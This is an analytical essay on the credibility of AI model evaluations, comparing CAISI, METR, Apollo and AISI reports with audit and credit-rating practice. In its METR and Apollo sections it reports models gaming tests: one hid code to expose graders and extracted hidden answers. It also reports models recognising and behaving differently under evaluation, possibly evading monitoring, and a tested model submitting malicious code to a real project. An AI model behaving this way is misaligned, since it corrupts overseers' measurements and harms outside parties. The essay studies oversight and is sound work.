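In May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the best American models. This figure comes from a statistical method originally developed for school exams. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and chooses the values that best fit the results under this formula:

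P(model *i* solves task *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI then converted the abilities to a points scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so if V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI looked for the date when American models had reached V4 Pro's level to get the lag in months.

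V4 Pro's results were uneven, which a single ability score doesn't show. It beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 97% to 92% on one mathematics exam but lost by 46% to 63% on a test of abstract reasoning. CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. More weight on mathematics would probably have shortened the lag, and a buyer who wants help with mathematics might reasonably ignore it.

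In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro performed about as well as American models that were two months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, which is a good defence against the charge that it picked tests to make the model look bad. CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which went against the earlier message about cost.

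The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* criticised CAISI for showing a widening gap between American and Chinese models, when an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant one. The disagreement may be partly about units, because a steady lag of eight months corresponds to a growing difference in ability if American models improve faster each year. The two organisations also use different tests, so neither chart refutes the other.

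CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) is even more careful. It has a scope section, lists the developer's claims beside CAISI's findings, and uses words such as "probably" where the evidence is uncertain. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) when it was released, with overall abilities similar to those of an American model from December 2025.

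The report is also open about what the tests leave out:

- CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and the developer's online service might behave differently.
- It tested whether people could get around the safeguards with prompts. Anyone who downloads the model can remove the safeguards altogether.
- Its biology test measured whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.
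- It measured the abilities of several American models with some safeguards switched off, so the public versions might do less.

In one CAISI safeguard test, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking but none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. A reader who saw only the first result would think the safeguards were much better than they are. Even if the model had refused all 30 requests, the sample would have been too small to rule out a failure rate of up to roughly 10%.

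### NIST's advice on wording claims

In January 2026 NIST published a draft of a voluntary guide for evaluators, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It advises them to report only conclusions that the test can support. According to NIST, an international network of government institutes has also published a list of key practices and open questions in AI measurement.

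A qualified version of Lutnick's statement might read like this:

*Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, published by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in September 2025, found that the best of four American models beat the best of three DeepSeek models on almost every performance benchmark. In simulations, agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were also much easier to hijack than agents using the American models. The evaluation did not include models from other foreign companies.

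This is less exciting, but a buyer could act on it. NIST wrote its advice for evaluators, but the overstatement here came from the politician in charge of them. The Commerce Department could easily fix this by letting CAISI's technical staff check any official statement about their results before it goes out.

### A federal review with secret rules

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, invites developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. Officials use classified tests of hacking ability, run by the National Security Agency (NSA), to decide which models qualify, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). The order states that it creates no licensing or preclearance requirement, according to Hecht, Barron and Teo in the law firm newsletter *AI* (2026). A developer can therefore decline to take part and still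 release its model.

The White House finished the detailed framework in early August but decided not to publish it. Axios's *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but not open models, and that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the administration refused to hand over key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for them.

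Because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer may advertise that it took part. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the framework is supposed to include rules on use and nondisclosure, which may settle the question. In any case, "approved by the US government" would be false, because the order does not provide for government approval. A 2024 federal rule already forbids businesses to misrepresent that a government body endorses them.

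A more carefully worded advertisement would be harder to stop. A developer could truthfully say "We gave the US government early access to this model," but customers couldn't find out whether officials tested the model, what they found, or whether the developer fixed any problems. Many would assume that officials were satisfied.

Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, because attackers could learn from them and developers could train on them. The reason for keeping the advertising rules secret is much less clear. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. That label seems premature for a voluntary scheme, but developers may find it hard to refuse if big customers begin to expect participation.

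CAISI has also stopped publishing its own reports. In *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, June 2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd cited press reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings, and asked the White House to let it continue. The centre still published its GLM-5.2 report in July. By November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it had stopped publishing research, had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and had no permanent director. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

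Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more influence and a larger budget, which is now $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. But more money would not help outside readers if the results stayed secret.

### Face recognition rankings and the IntelliVision case

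NIST has tested face recognition software for much longer than it has tested chatbots. Developers submit their programs, and NIST runs them on its own collections of photographs and publishes the error rates. Companies like to advertise a high rank. Since NIST ranks programs on several tasks and kinds of photograph, more than one company can truthfully claim first place.

Public results can also expose false advertising. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business claims, brought a complaint against IntelliVision, a maker of face recognition software. The FTC challenged four claims:

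| IntelliVision's claim | The FTC's allegation |
|---|---|
| Its accuracy was among the highest on the market | Its programs were not among the 100 best that NIST had tested as of December 19, 2023 |
| The software had zero gender or racial bias | The company had no evidence for this |
| It had trained the software on millions of faces | It had used images of about 100,000 people and made variants of them |
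| A photo or video could not fool the software | The company lacked adequate tests |

Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* gives the ranking and the training figures. A program outside the top 100 might still make few mistakes if many good programs have nearly equal scores, but it can't be among the most accurate on the market, as IntelliVision claimed its program was.

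The company settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The order, issued on January 8, 2025, bars IntelliVision from making claims about its software's accuracy, effectiveness or lack of bias without competent testing to support them. The company may still sell software that performs poorly, as long as it does not misdescribe the software.

The IntelliVision case is a strong argument for publishing official tests. The FTC could compare the company's accuracy claim with public test results that NIST had produced for other purposes, and a competitor or journalist could have done the same. If a chatbot company now claims to have the safest model, CAISI may have results that contradict the claim, but nobody outside the government can check.

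### An official report as evidence at trial

A report offered to prove that its contents are true is normally hearsay. Rule 803(8) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for public records, including factual findings from a legally authorised investigation. The side offering the report does not have to call the person who wrote it to testify. In a criminal case, only the defendant can use the exception for such findings, so prosecutors could not rely on it to put a NIST report on face recognition before a jury.

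The Supreme Court read "factual findings" broadly in *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988). After a Navy training plane crashed, killing both pilots, a Navy investigator concluded that pilot error was the most probable cause. The Court held that a report's conclusions and opinions are admissible as evidence along with its facts, provided that they rest on a factual investigation and are trustworthy.

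The other side can keep the report out of evidence by showing that its sources or other circumstances make it untrustworthy. Judges usually consider how soon the investigation took place, how skilled the investigators were, whether they held a hearing, and whether they had a motive to reach a particular result.

Suppose a company builds an email agent on DeepSeek's R1-0528, and an attacker hijacks the agent and steals a customer's passwords. The customer sues and offers the 2025 CAISI report to prove that the model was easy to hijack. The tests were recent and CAISI's staff were experts, which favours admitting the report. The company could answer that CAISI held no hearing, that it used private benchmarks, and that its political superiors wanted American models to win. Courts often exclude interim findings by an agency's staff, so the company could also point out that CAISI called the results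 preliminary.

A judge might reasonably admit the hijacking results but exclude Lutnick's comments, which are a politician's opinion rather than a finding. The judge should also ask whether the simulated attacks resembled the real one. The company would have nobody to cross-examine about the benchmarks, but it could call its own expert to repeat the public tests.

The new reporting line to the White House could make later reports easier to challenge. A lawyer would need to prove only that the circumstances made the results untrustworthy, not that anyone had changed them. CAISI could protect itself by setting its methods in advance, as it did for V4 Pro, and by publishing results that embarrass American companies as well as Chinese ones.

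### A British test that affected a real software project

An official evaluator also has to run its tests safely. In July 2026, a model that AISI was testing submitted malicious code to a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. AISI had left the model connected to the internet with its safeguards against hacking switched off. AISI's own account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, found that no harm had resulted.

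Testers often have good reasons to switch safeguards off, but doing so makes mistakes in the test setup much more dangerous. A chemistry laboratory that measured accurately but let its samples leak would not be considered competent, and AI laboratories should be held to the same standard. Anyone deciding whether to trust an evaluator with powerful models should ask how it isolates them, who watches the tests as they run, and how quickly it warns outsiders if something escapes.

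Private firms could lose an accreditation or a client after an accident like this. A government institute has less to lose, so an outside body should inspect its safety arrangements too. AISI deserves credit for investigating the incident in public, which helps other evaluators avoid the same mistake.

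## Limits that evaluators state in their own reports

CAISI's recent reports list what their tests left out, and private evaluators of frontier models have begun to do the same. Some also disclose that the developer could have blocked part of the text. Apollo Research declined to assess one model because it doubted that its tests could show much.

### Three evaluations from 2025 and 2026

METR evaluated OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026 (METR, 2026). Between those evaluations, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, worked on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic included Apollo's summary in the *System Card* (2026) it published with the model.

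| | METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Apollo on Claude Opus 4.6 | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A pre-release version, from November 4 | Early versions, from January 24 and 26 | The final version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning |
| Time | Two weeks | Less than the 12 days before release | Not stated |
| Control of the text | OpenAI had to approve it | Apollo co-wrote and endorsed a summary for Anthropic's document | OpenAI had to approve it |
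| Conclusion | A low-risk improvement on earlier models | No formal assessment | The model would not enable fully automated AI research |
| Main stated limit | The conclusion covers only automated AI research and models that copy themselves and escape control | The tests are not evidence for or against the model's alignment | No estimate of the model's abilities is robust |

The blogger miclchen compiled the testing times in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* from public documents with the help of a language model, and advises readers to check the originals.

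### METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was hard to measure because METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model hid code in a draft submission to expose the tests that would grade its work. On another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

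The result depends almost entirely on what the evaluator does with the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably |

The top of the second range is more than five years of full-time work. A journalist could truthfully attribute any of the three estimates to METR, so it matters that METR says none of them is robust.

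METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The inference is sensible, but the main conclusion does not come mainly from METR's own tests. An insurer looking for an independent check on OpenAI's figures would therefore get a weaker one than they might expect from the label "independent external evaluation".

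METR focused on what Sol could do, but also noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR was partly reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught these fairly obvious problems, because it thought the monitoring would probably catch worse ones too, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It added that a future model that showed much less misbehaviour could worry it more, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

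This can sound like a theory that no test result could refute. METR responds that testing before release can't settle the question, and that evaluators need deep access to the developer's internal systems. This is probably the most important limit in the report, because it will apply even to later models that appear to have fewer problems.

METR also reported that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post because METR had seen confidential material. Both sides informally understood that this review was about trade secrets, and METR wrote that it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

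METR's report on Codex-Max included a similar note. After METR's earlier report on GPT-5, Sato, a METR employee, listed on a web forum what METR had redacted, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He wrote that none of it affected the conclusions. Publishing a list like this is good practice and takes little effort, but it can't reassure readers about a report that a developer blocked altogether, since they may never learn that the report existed.

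### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

In preliminary tests of Opus 4.6, Apollo found no serious signs of misalignment, which means pursuing goals the developer did not intend. But the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo decided that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time to develop. It chose to give no formal assessment "at this stage". Anthropic released the model on February 5, ten days after Apollo received the second version.

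Evaluation awareness was therefore only part of the reason. Apollo might have reached a conclusion with more time.

A hypothetical example shows why Apollo's clean results were such weak evidence of alignment. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being badly misaligned, and a well-behaved model always passes the tests. If a misaligned model doesn't detect the tests, it might pass only 5% of the time, and a pass would cut the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 0.6%. If it detects the tests and behaves well during them, it might pass 95% of the time, and a pass would cut the chance only to about 9.5%. An evaluator who can't tell which case applies learns very little from a pass.

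The refusal still gives readers a reason to put less weight on clean results from similar tests, including the developer's own. It also shows that the developer released the model before a specialist evaluator was ready to judge it. It is not evidence that the model is dangerous, and anyone who cites it as a failed test is misreading it.

The UK's AISI tested an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days. In these tests, the model never sabotaged AI safety research. It mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. But when AISI showed it two conversations and asked which one was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, more often than either predecessor. A model can evidently get better at recognising tests while mentioning them less, so evaluators can't measure this awareness just by counting how often the model mentions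 being tested.

AISI listed the limits below its findings. The model might sabotage research only very rarely, or only when it was confident that nobody would catch it. AISI had tried a limited number of scenarios and had not tested other kinds of harm. AISI's choice to publish and Apollo's refusal to give a formal assessment are both defensible. AISI reported what happened in its own tests, which remains true even if the model recognised that it was being tested, while a formal assessment from Apollo would have been a judgement about the model.

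Anthropic reported the refusal fairly in one respect, in that it gave Apollo's work its own heading, wrote that the testing "did not yield conclusive results" and printed the summary Apollo had endorsed. But this appears on page 119 of a document of more than 200 pages. In the abstract, Anthropic calls Opus 4.6 "a well-aligned model" and does not mention Apollo. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes Anthropic for treating the refusal as a footnote when it should have been an alarm. "Alarm" seems too strong, but a refusal by an outside evaluator does belong in the abstract.

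Anthropic made a serious attempt to answer Apollo's concern about awareness by suppressing the model's internal signals of being in a test and rerunning some tests. It concluded that awareness might modestly reduce bad behaviour, and that an unaware Opus 4.6 would behave only slightly worse than the main tests had found. When METR reviewed Anthropic's case about sabotage in March, it still thought awareness might have weakened the results, and it pointed to some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

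### The Evaluator Forum's standard and the September letter

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, wrote AEF-1, the voluntary standard, to give evaluators common terms to ask for. METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). SecureBio describes how it applies the main parts:

- It asks for a version of the model without safety filters. If it thinks its access was inadequate, its public report must mention this.
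- It never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it discloses any funding it does accept.
- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the wording of its reports.
- Developers may point out confidential information, but they may not redact a result because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it indicates whether this materially affects the conclusions.

The last rule is especially useful because a reader can't judge a blacked-out passage. SecureBio also publishes its own report alongside the developer's where it can, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Readers would have been less likely to miss Apollo's summary of its work on Opus 4.6 if it had been on its own page.

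Developers seem to fall furthest short of the standard on evaluation time. AEF-1's minimum is 20 business days, which the EU's Code of Practice also considers appropriate for most evaluations. The longest recent case that miclchen found was GPT-5, which METR received four weeks before release and evaluated for three. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. NPR reports that it had even less time with Astra and narrowed the scope of its assessment. Narrowing the scope was honest, but it also meant that a shorter deadline produced a report with less in it to worry a reader.

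In September 2026 more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the letter urges developers to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. It also suggests that each developer give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff, which would make it harder for the developer to suppress one critical report.

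Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that as late as October 5 both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They were particularly worried that "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company, might take its secrets to a rival.

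Anthropic replied that it left conclusions and publication decisions to evaluators it already knew, but reserved the right to approve reports from new firms while the two sides got used to each other. OpenAI denied seeking approval of full texts. It said it redacts confidential information and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

Developers have secrets worth protecting, but those secrets can include facts a reader needs to judge an evaluation. METR praised OpenAI for not training its models against their written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. Another developer that did train a model this way could call the method a trade secret. An evaluator who had to leave it out of the report would then be omitting the best reason to distrust a favorable result.

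An evaluator can also soften a report without anyone asking. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want developers to let them back in. Independent testing after release avoids some of this pressure. OpenAI's 2025 terms let evaluators publish without approval if they tested the released model on their own, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). But outsiders rarely get to test a released model without its safeguards unless the model is one that anyone can download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, of which only three had no company involvement, and all three concern Chinese models.

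### What financial auditors do when they can't be sure

Company auditors have standard terms for how confident they are. An ordinary audit gives *reasonable* assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence, and the auditor states a positive opinion that the accounts are fair. A cheaper review gives only *limited* assurance. The reviewer mostly questions managers and looks for odd patterns in the figures, then reports that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts are wrong. AISI's finding of no sabotage in its own tests is much closer to limited assurance, so a buyer who treats it as reasonable assurance is reading too much into it.

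Auditors also choose among four kinds of opinion, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come close to two of them. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but disputed parts of Anthropic's argument. METR (2026) was much harsher in its original review of a later report, finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research.

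| Audit opinion | What the auditor means | Closest AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in all important respects | METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for two risks only |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a specified problem | METR's March review of the sabotage case |
| Adverse | The errors are so serious and widespread that the accounts are misleading | METR's original review of the automated research case |
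| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence to form an opinion | Apollo on Claude Opus 4.6 |

METR's finding only loosely matches an adverse opinion. An auditor who gives an adverse opinion believes that the accounts are wrong, whereas METR found the argument inadequate, which leaves open whether the risk really was very low. In its later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR explains how the review differs from the original. It also tries to mark every conclusion that depends on non-public evidence, such as Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, so that readers can see which parts they have to take on trust.

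A company listed in the United States generally can't meet its reporting duties with accounts that carry an adverse opinion or a disclaimer, so it has a strong reason to give the auditor whatever is missing. Apollo's refusal put no such pressure on Anthropic, which could release Opus 4.6 on schedule. Auditors also have detailed rules about how much evidence is enough. AI evaluators mostly have to decide for themselves, so one firm could issue a disclaimer where another would give a qualified opinion on the same evidence.

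Some AI auditors want to adopt the accountants' rules directly. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, BABL AI, a firm that sells AI audits, recommends ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts. The standard distinguishes four roles: the party responsible for the subject, the party that commissions the work, the practitioner who does it, and the people who will use the report. In most AI evaluations, the developer fills the first two roles. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrowed from accounting more selectively when they designed a template for AI assurance reports in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They tried their process on a company's document tagging tool and a public agency's housing allocation tool, and found problems specific to each.

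### Four levels of assurance for frontier developers

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for showing readers how much confidence an audit supports. Miles Brundage, the lead author, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which run from short audits of one system to continuous checks that could withstand a dishonest developer:

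| Level | Access and duration | Resistance to deception | Confidence it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, for a limited period | Low, because the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides | Mainly claims about one system |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information | Better, because the auditor relies less on the company's statements | Claims about risks across the company |
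| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and procedures | Higher, because the auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted | Stronger claims about the whole company |
| AAL-4 | Deeper still, with continuous checks | The auditor can rule out significant deception | Claims that hold even if the company wanted to mislead |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. They don't think anyone can yet carry out the top two levels.

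Even in an ordinary evaluation, it is hard to rule out deception by the developer. METR accessed GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's servers, so it had to trust that OpenAI was running the version it named. Nothing suggests that OpenAI cheated, but an auditor who wanted to prove that it hadn't would need some way to inspect the servers, and the developer would have good security reasons to refuse.

The levels would let readers see at once that two favourable reports deserve different amounts of trust. They would also make it awkward for a developer to call four days of testing an audit. To protect trade secrets, the proposal allows auditors to publish a redacted version while directors, and sometimes regulators, get the full report.

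An audit's AAL describes the auditor's work, but the public may take it for a grade of the company. A company with an AAL-2 audit sounds safer than one with an AAL-1 audit, even if the first audit found terrible security and the second found nothing wrong. Advertisements should therefore never print the level without the findings. The proposal's 48 listed authors include three people from METR and two from Apollo, who might one day earn a living from this work but are also among the few people who know what it involves.

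### Whether clearer reports correct readers' expectations

Accountants have worried since the 1970s about an "expectation gap", in which readers infer more from an audit report than the auditor meant. Many people believe, for example, that a clean report means the auditor searched for every fraud or that the company is a good investment.

In *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (1993), Brenda Porter surveyed auditors and members of the public in New Zealand. She attributed about 34% of the gap between what the public expects of auditors and how they perform to unreasonable expectations, and 16% to auditors who fell short of existing standards. The other half came from duties that the public could reasonably expect of auditors but that the standards did not require. Clearer reports could at best correct the unreasonable expectations, and closing the rest of the gap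 would require auditors to do more or better work.

Evidence on longer reports is mixed. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Audit Expectation Gap* (1994), Gary Monroe and David Woodliff found that new wording in Australian audit reports, which explained what auditors and managers were each responsible for, generally narrowed the gap between auditors' and readers' beliefs, though some new differences appeared.

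In a later experiment, however, Anna Gold, Ulfert Gronewold and Christiane Pott gave auditors, financial analysts and students in Germany either a full report with the standard explanations or only the auditor's opinion. They found in *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap* (2012) that the explanations did not reduce the gap. Readers still expected much more of auditors than auditors thought they had promised.

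These studies concern company accounts, but they give AI evaluators little reason to think that another page of standard explanation will help. Most cautious phrases similarly failed to sway mock jurors who read about firearm evidence. Experienced readers learn to skip a paragraph that is the same in every report, but a statement of what an evaluator did not test in a particular system is at least new to them each time.

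### Whether disclaimers mainly protect the evaluator

A critic could argue that evaluators list limits to protect themselves from blame. If a model later causes harm, the evaluator can point to a warning deep in its report that testing cannot guarantee safety. It can do this even if the harmed user never saw the warning and the developer advertised only the report's first page.

Research on juries gives this objection some support. Since 2019 auditors of large American companies have had to describe "critical audit matters", the especially difficult judgements in an audit. In *Risk Disclosure Preceding Negative Outcomes* (2016), Kelsey Brasel and colleagues found that mock jurors in some conditions held the auditor less liable for missing a fraud if the report had flagged the area, because they thought the investor could have foreseen the problem. But Christine Gimbar and colleagues found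 in *The Effects of Critical Audit Matter Paragraphs and Accounting Standard Precision on Auditor Liability* (2016) that such disclosures could increase liability when the accounting rules were precise. A warning can also suggest that the auditor knew where to look and still missed the problem.

A disclaimer is useful if a reader could act differently after seeing it. "No evaluation can guarantee safety" is true of every report, so it does not help anyone choose between two chatbots. "We did not test replies in Malay" is more useful, because a hospital with Malay-speaking patients can then order another test. Disclosing that gap can be awkward for the evaluator, since the client may not want to advertise it. METR's note about OpenAI's right to block conclusions is also useful. It protects METR, but it also gives readers a fact about the contract that they could not have discovered themselves.

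A list of exclusions can become a substitute for testing. An evaluator could skip every difficult test, list each one as out of scope and still produce an honest report. Full disclosure would not fix this, so a buyer should treat a long list of important exclusions as a reason to pay for more testing.

### A scope statement for 300 tests

For the chatbot that passed 300 tests, a useful statement would fit at the top of the first page, next to the result. It would give the remaining risk as a number of failures, since few readers can turn a 1% bound into daily harm. It would also disclose who could change the text and when the finding expires:

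> Between March 2 and March 6, we sent 300 prompts to version 4.2 of the chatbot through the website that customers use. We found no dangerous replies. If the prompts were independent and typical of real use, and our scoring missed nothing, a failure rate above 1% is unlikely. At 100,000 conversations a day, there could still be as many as 1,000 dangerous replies daily. We did not test long conversations or any language except English, and we did not check whether the model recognised our prompts as tests. We asked for a version without safety filters, but the developer refused. The developer paid us and read this report before publication. It removed one passage about how its filters work, but this does not affect our conclusion. Our finding no longer applies once the developer changes the model, its instructions or its filters.

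## Official reliance on credit ratings, website seals and pollution audits

AI developers usually choose and pay their own evaluators, and critics expect this arrangement to go wrong because it did in the bond market. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits risk repeating the mistakes of credit ratings, which bond sellers could effectively shop for before the 2008 financial crisis. Privacy seals for websites and pollution audits in India provide clearer evidence, because researchers compared the assessors' findings with independent measurements.

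### How the law came to depend on credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The safest bonds get AAA. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, let brokers hold less capital against possible losses on a bond if "nationally recognized" agencies rated it highly enough. The SEC recognised Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch without publishing a test of competence. Other regulators later used the same agencies' ratings in rules on what banks, insurers and money market funds could hold.

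At about the same time, the agencies stopped relying on fees from investors and began charging issuers, the companies and other bodies that sell bonds. Issuers were now paying for opinions that helped determine who could buy their bonds. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy called ratings "regulatory licenses", because an issuer had a reason to buy a good one even if investors learned nothing from it.

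The system did the most damage with mortgage securities. A bank bundled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the payments in layers, with the top layer paid first. It could show its plan to several agencies, hear their preliminary views and hire the most generous one. Suppose three honest agencies each have a 20% chance of mistakenly rating a bad security AAA. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The bank can therefore more than double the error rate without corrupting anyone. An AI developer could do the same by hiring three evaluators and publishing only the most favorable report.

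There is also evidence that payment affected the agencies' opinions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies. In one, a single agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did. The other compared an agency that charged issuers with one that charged investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

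The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006. A downgraded security may still pay investors in full, however. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig later found that AAA mortgage securities issued up to 2008 had lost an average of only 2.3% by the end of 2013. That loss is much smaller than the downgrades suggest, but still large for securities that regulators and investors treated as almost riskless.

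Conflicts of interest were one cause, but the agencies' models also gave too little weight to a nationwide fall in house prices. An agency with no financial interest in the result could have made the same mistake, so changing who pays AI evaluators would not by itself make their methods sound.

### What happened when Congress made the agencies liable

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and find other ways to judge whether a debt was safe. Section 939G made the rating agencies easier to sue.

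US securities law requires an expert's consent before their opinion appears in the official documents for a new security, and the expert can then be liable if the opinion is materially misleading. An SEC rule had exempted the recognised rating agencies. The law firm Chapman and Cutler explains that Section 939G cancelled this exemption, so issuers needed an agency's consent before including its rating.

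Fitch and other agencies planned to keep publishing ratings but would not consent to appear in the documents until they fully understood the liability, according to Morgan Lewis (2010), another law firm. SEC rules required issuers of asset-backed securities, which include bundles of mortgages and car loans, to disclose any rating that a sale depended on, and issuers now needed the agency's consent to do so. Without that consent, the market for new asset-backed securities froze.

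The SEC's staff gave way on July 22, 2010, the day the section took effect, and let issuers leave out the ratings for six months (Cross, 2010, *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market*). In November the agencies were still refusing, and the staff extended the relief "pending further notice". The SEC's *Regulation AB Item 1120* (2010), the letter granting the extension, explains that without the relief, issuers could not have sold these securities through the registered market, where investors have more legal protection.

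Investors could still look up the ratings elsewhere, so the agencies kept their influence and avoided the new liability. Massachusetts objected that the letters deprived investors of the "duty of competence" that Congress had created. The relief was still in force more than 11 years later, when Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022) asked the SEC to end it.

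Other assessors might accept liability even though the rating agencies refused it. Accountants consent to appear as experts in the same kind of documents and face the same kind of lawsuit. But the rating agencies had almost nothing to lose by refusing, since issuers kept paying them and the regulator had no one else to rely on.

A government that requires AI evaluations could face the same problem, because so few organisations can do them. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors would avoid it by giving verifiers broad immunity. A legislature that prefers to hold evaluators liable should at least decide in advance what happens if they all refuse. It could, for example, have a public body do the evaluations in the meantime.

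### What replaced the ratings

Regulators mostly replaced ratings with the judgement of the institutions they regulate. Since 2012 federal bank regulators have expected banks to judge for themselves whether a borrower can repay, though banks may still consult ratings. In 2013 the SEC took ratings out of the 1975 capital rule and let brokers use their own written procedures. These changes ended the rating agencies' special status in those rules, but a bank that judges its own investments has a reason to find them safe.

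In 2009, state insurance regulators stopped using ratings to set the capital that insurers must hold against home mortgage securities. They hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate the likely losses instead, which meant that regulators, rather than issuers, chose the assessor.

But the new system also dropped the requirement to hold capital against *unexpected* losses. In *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (2022), Bo Becker, Marcus Opp and Farzad Saidi found that insurers then became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded investments. Using an independent assessor did not make the system cautious, because the regulators had also changed how they used its estimates.

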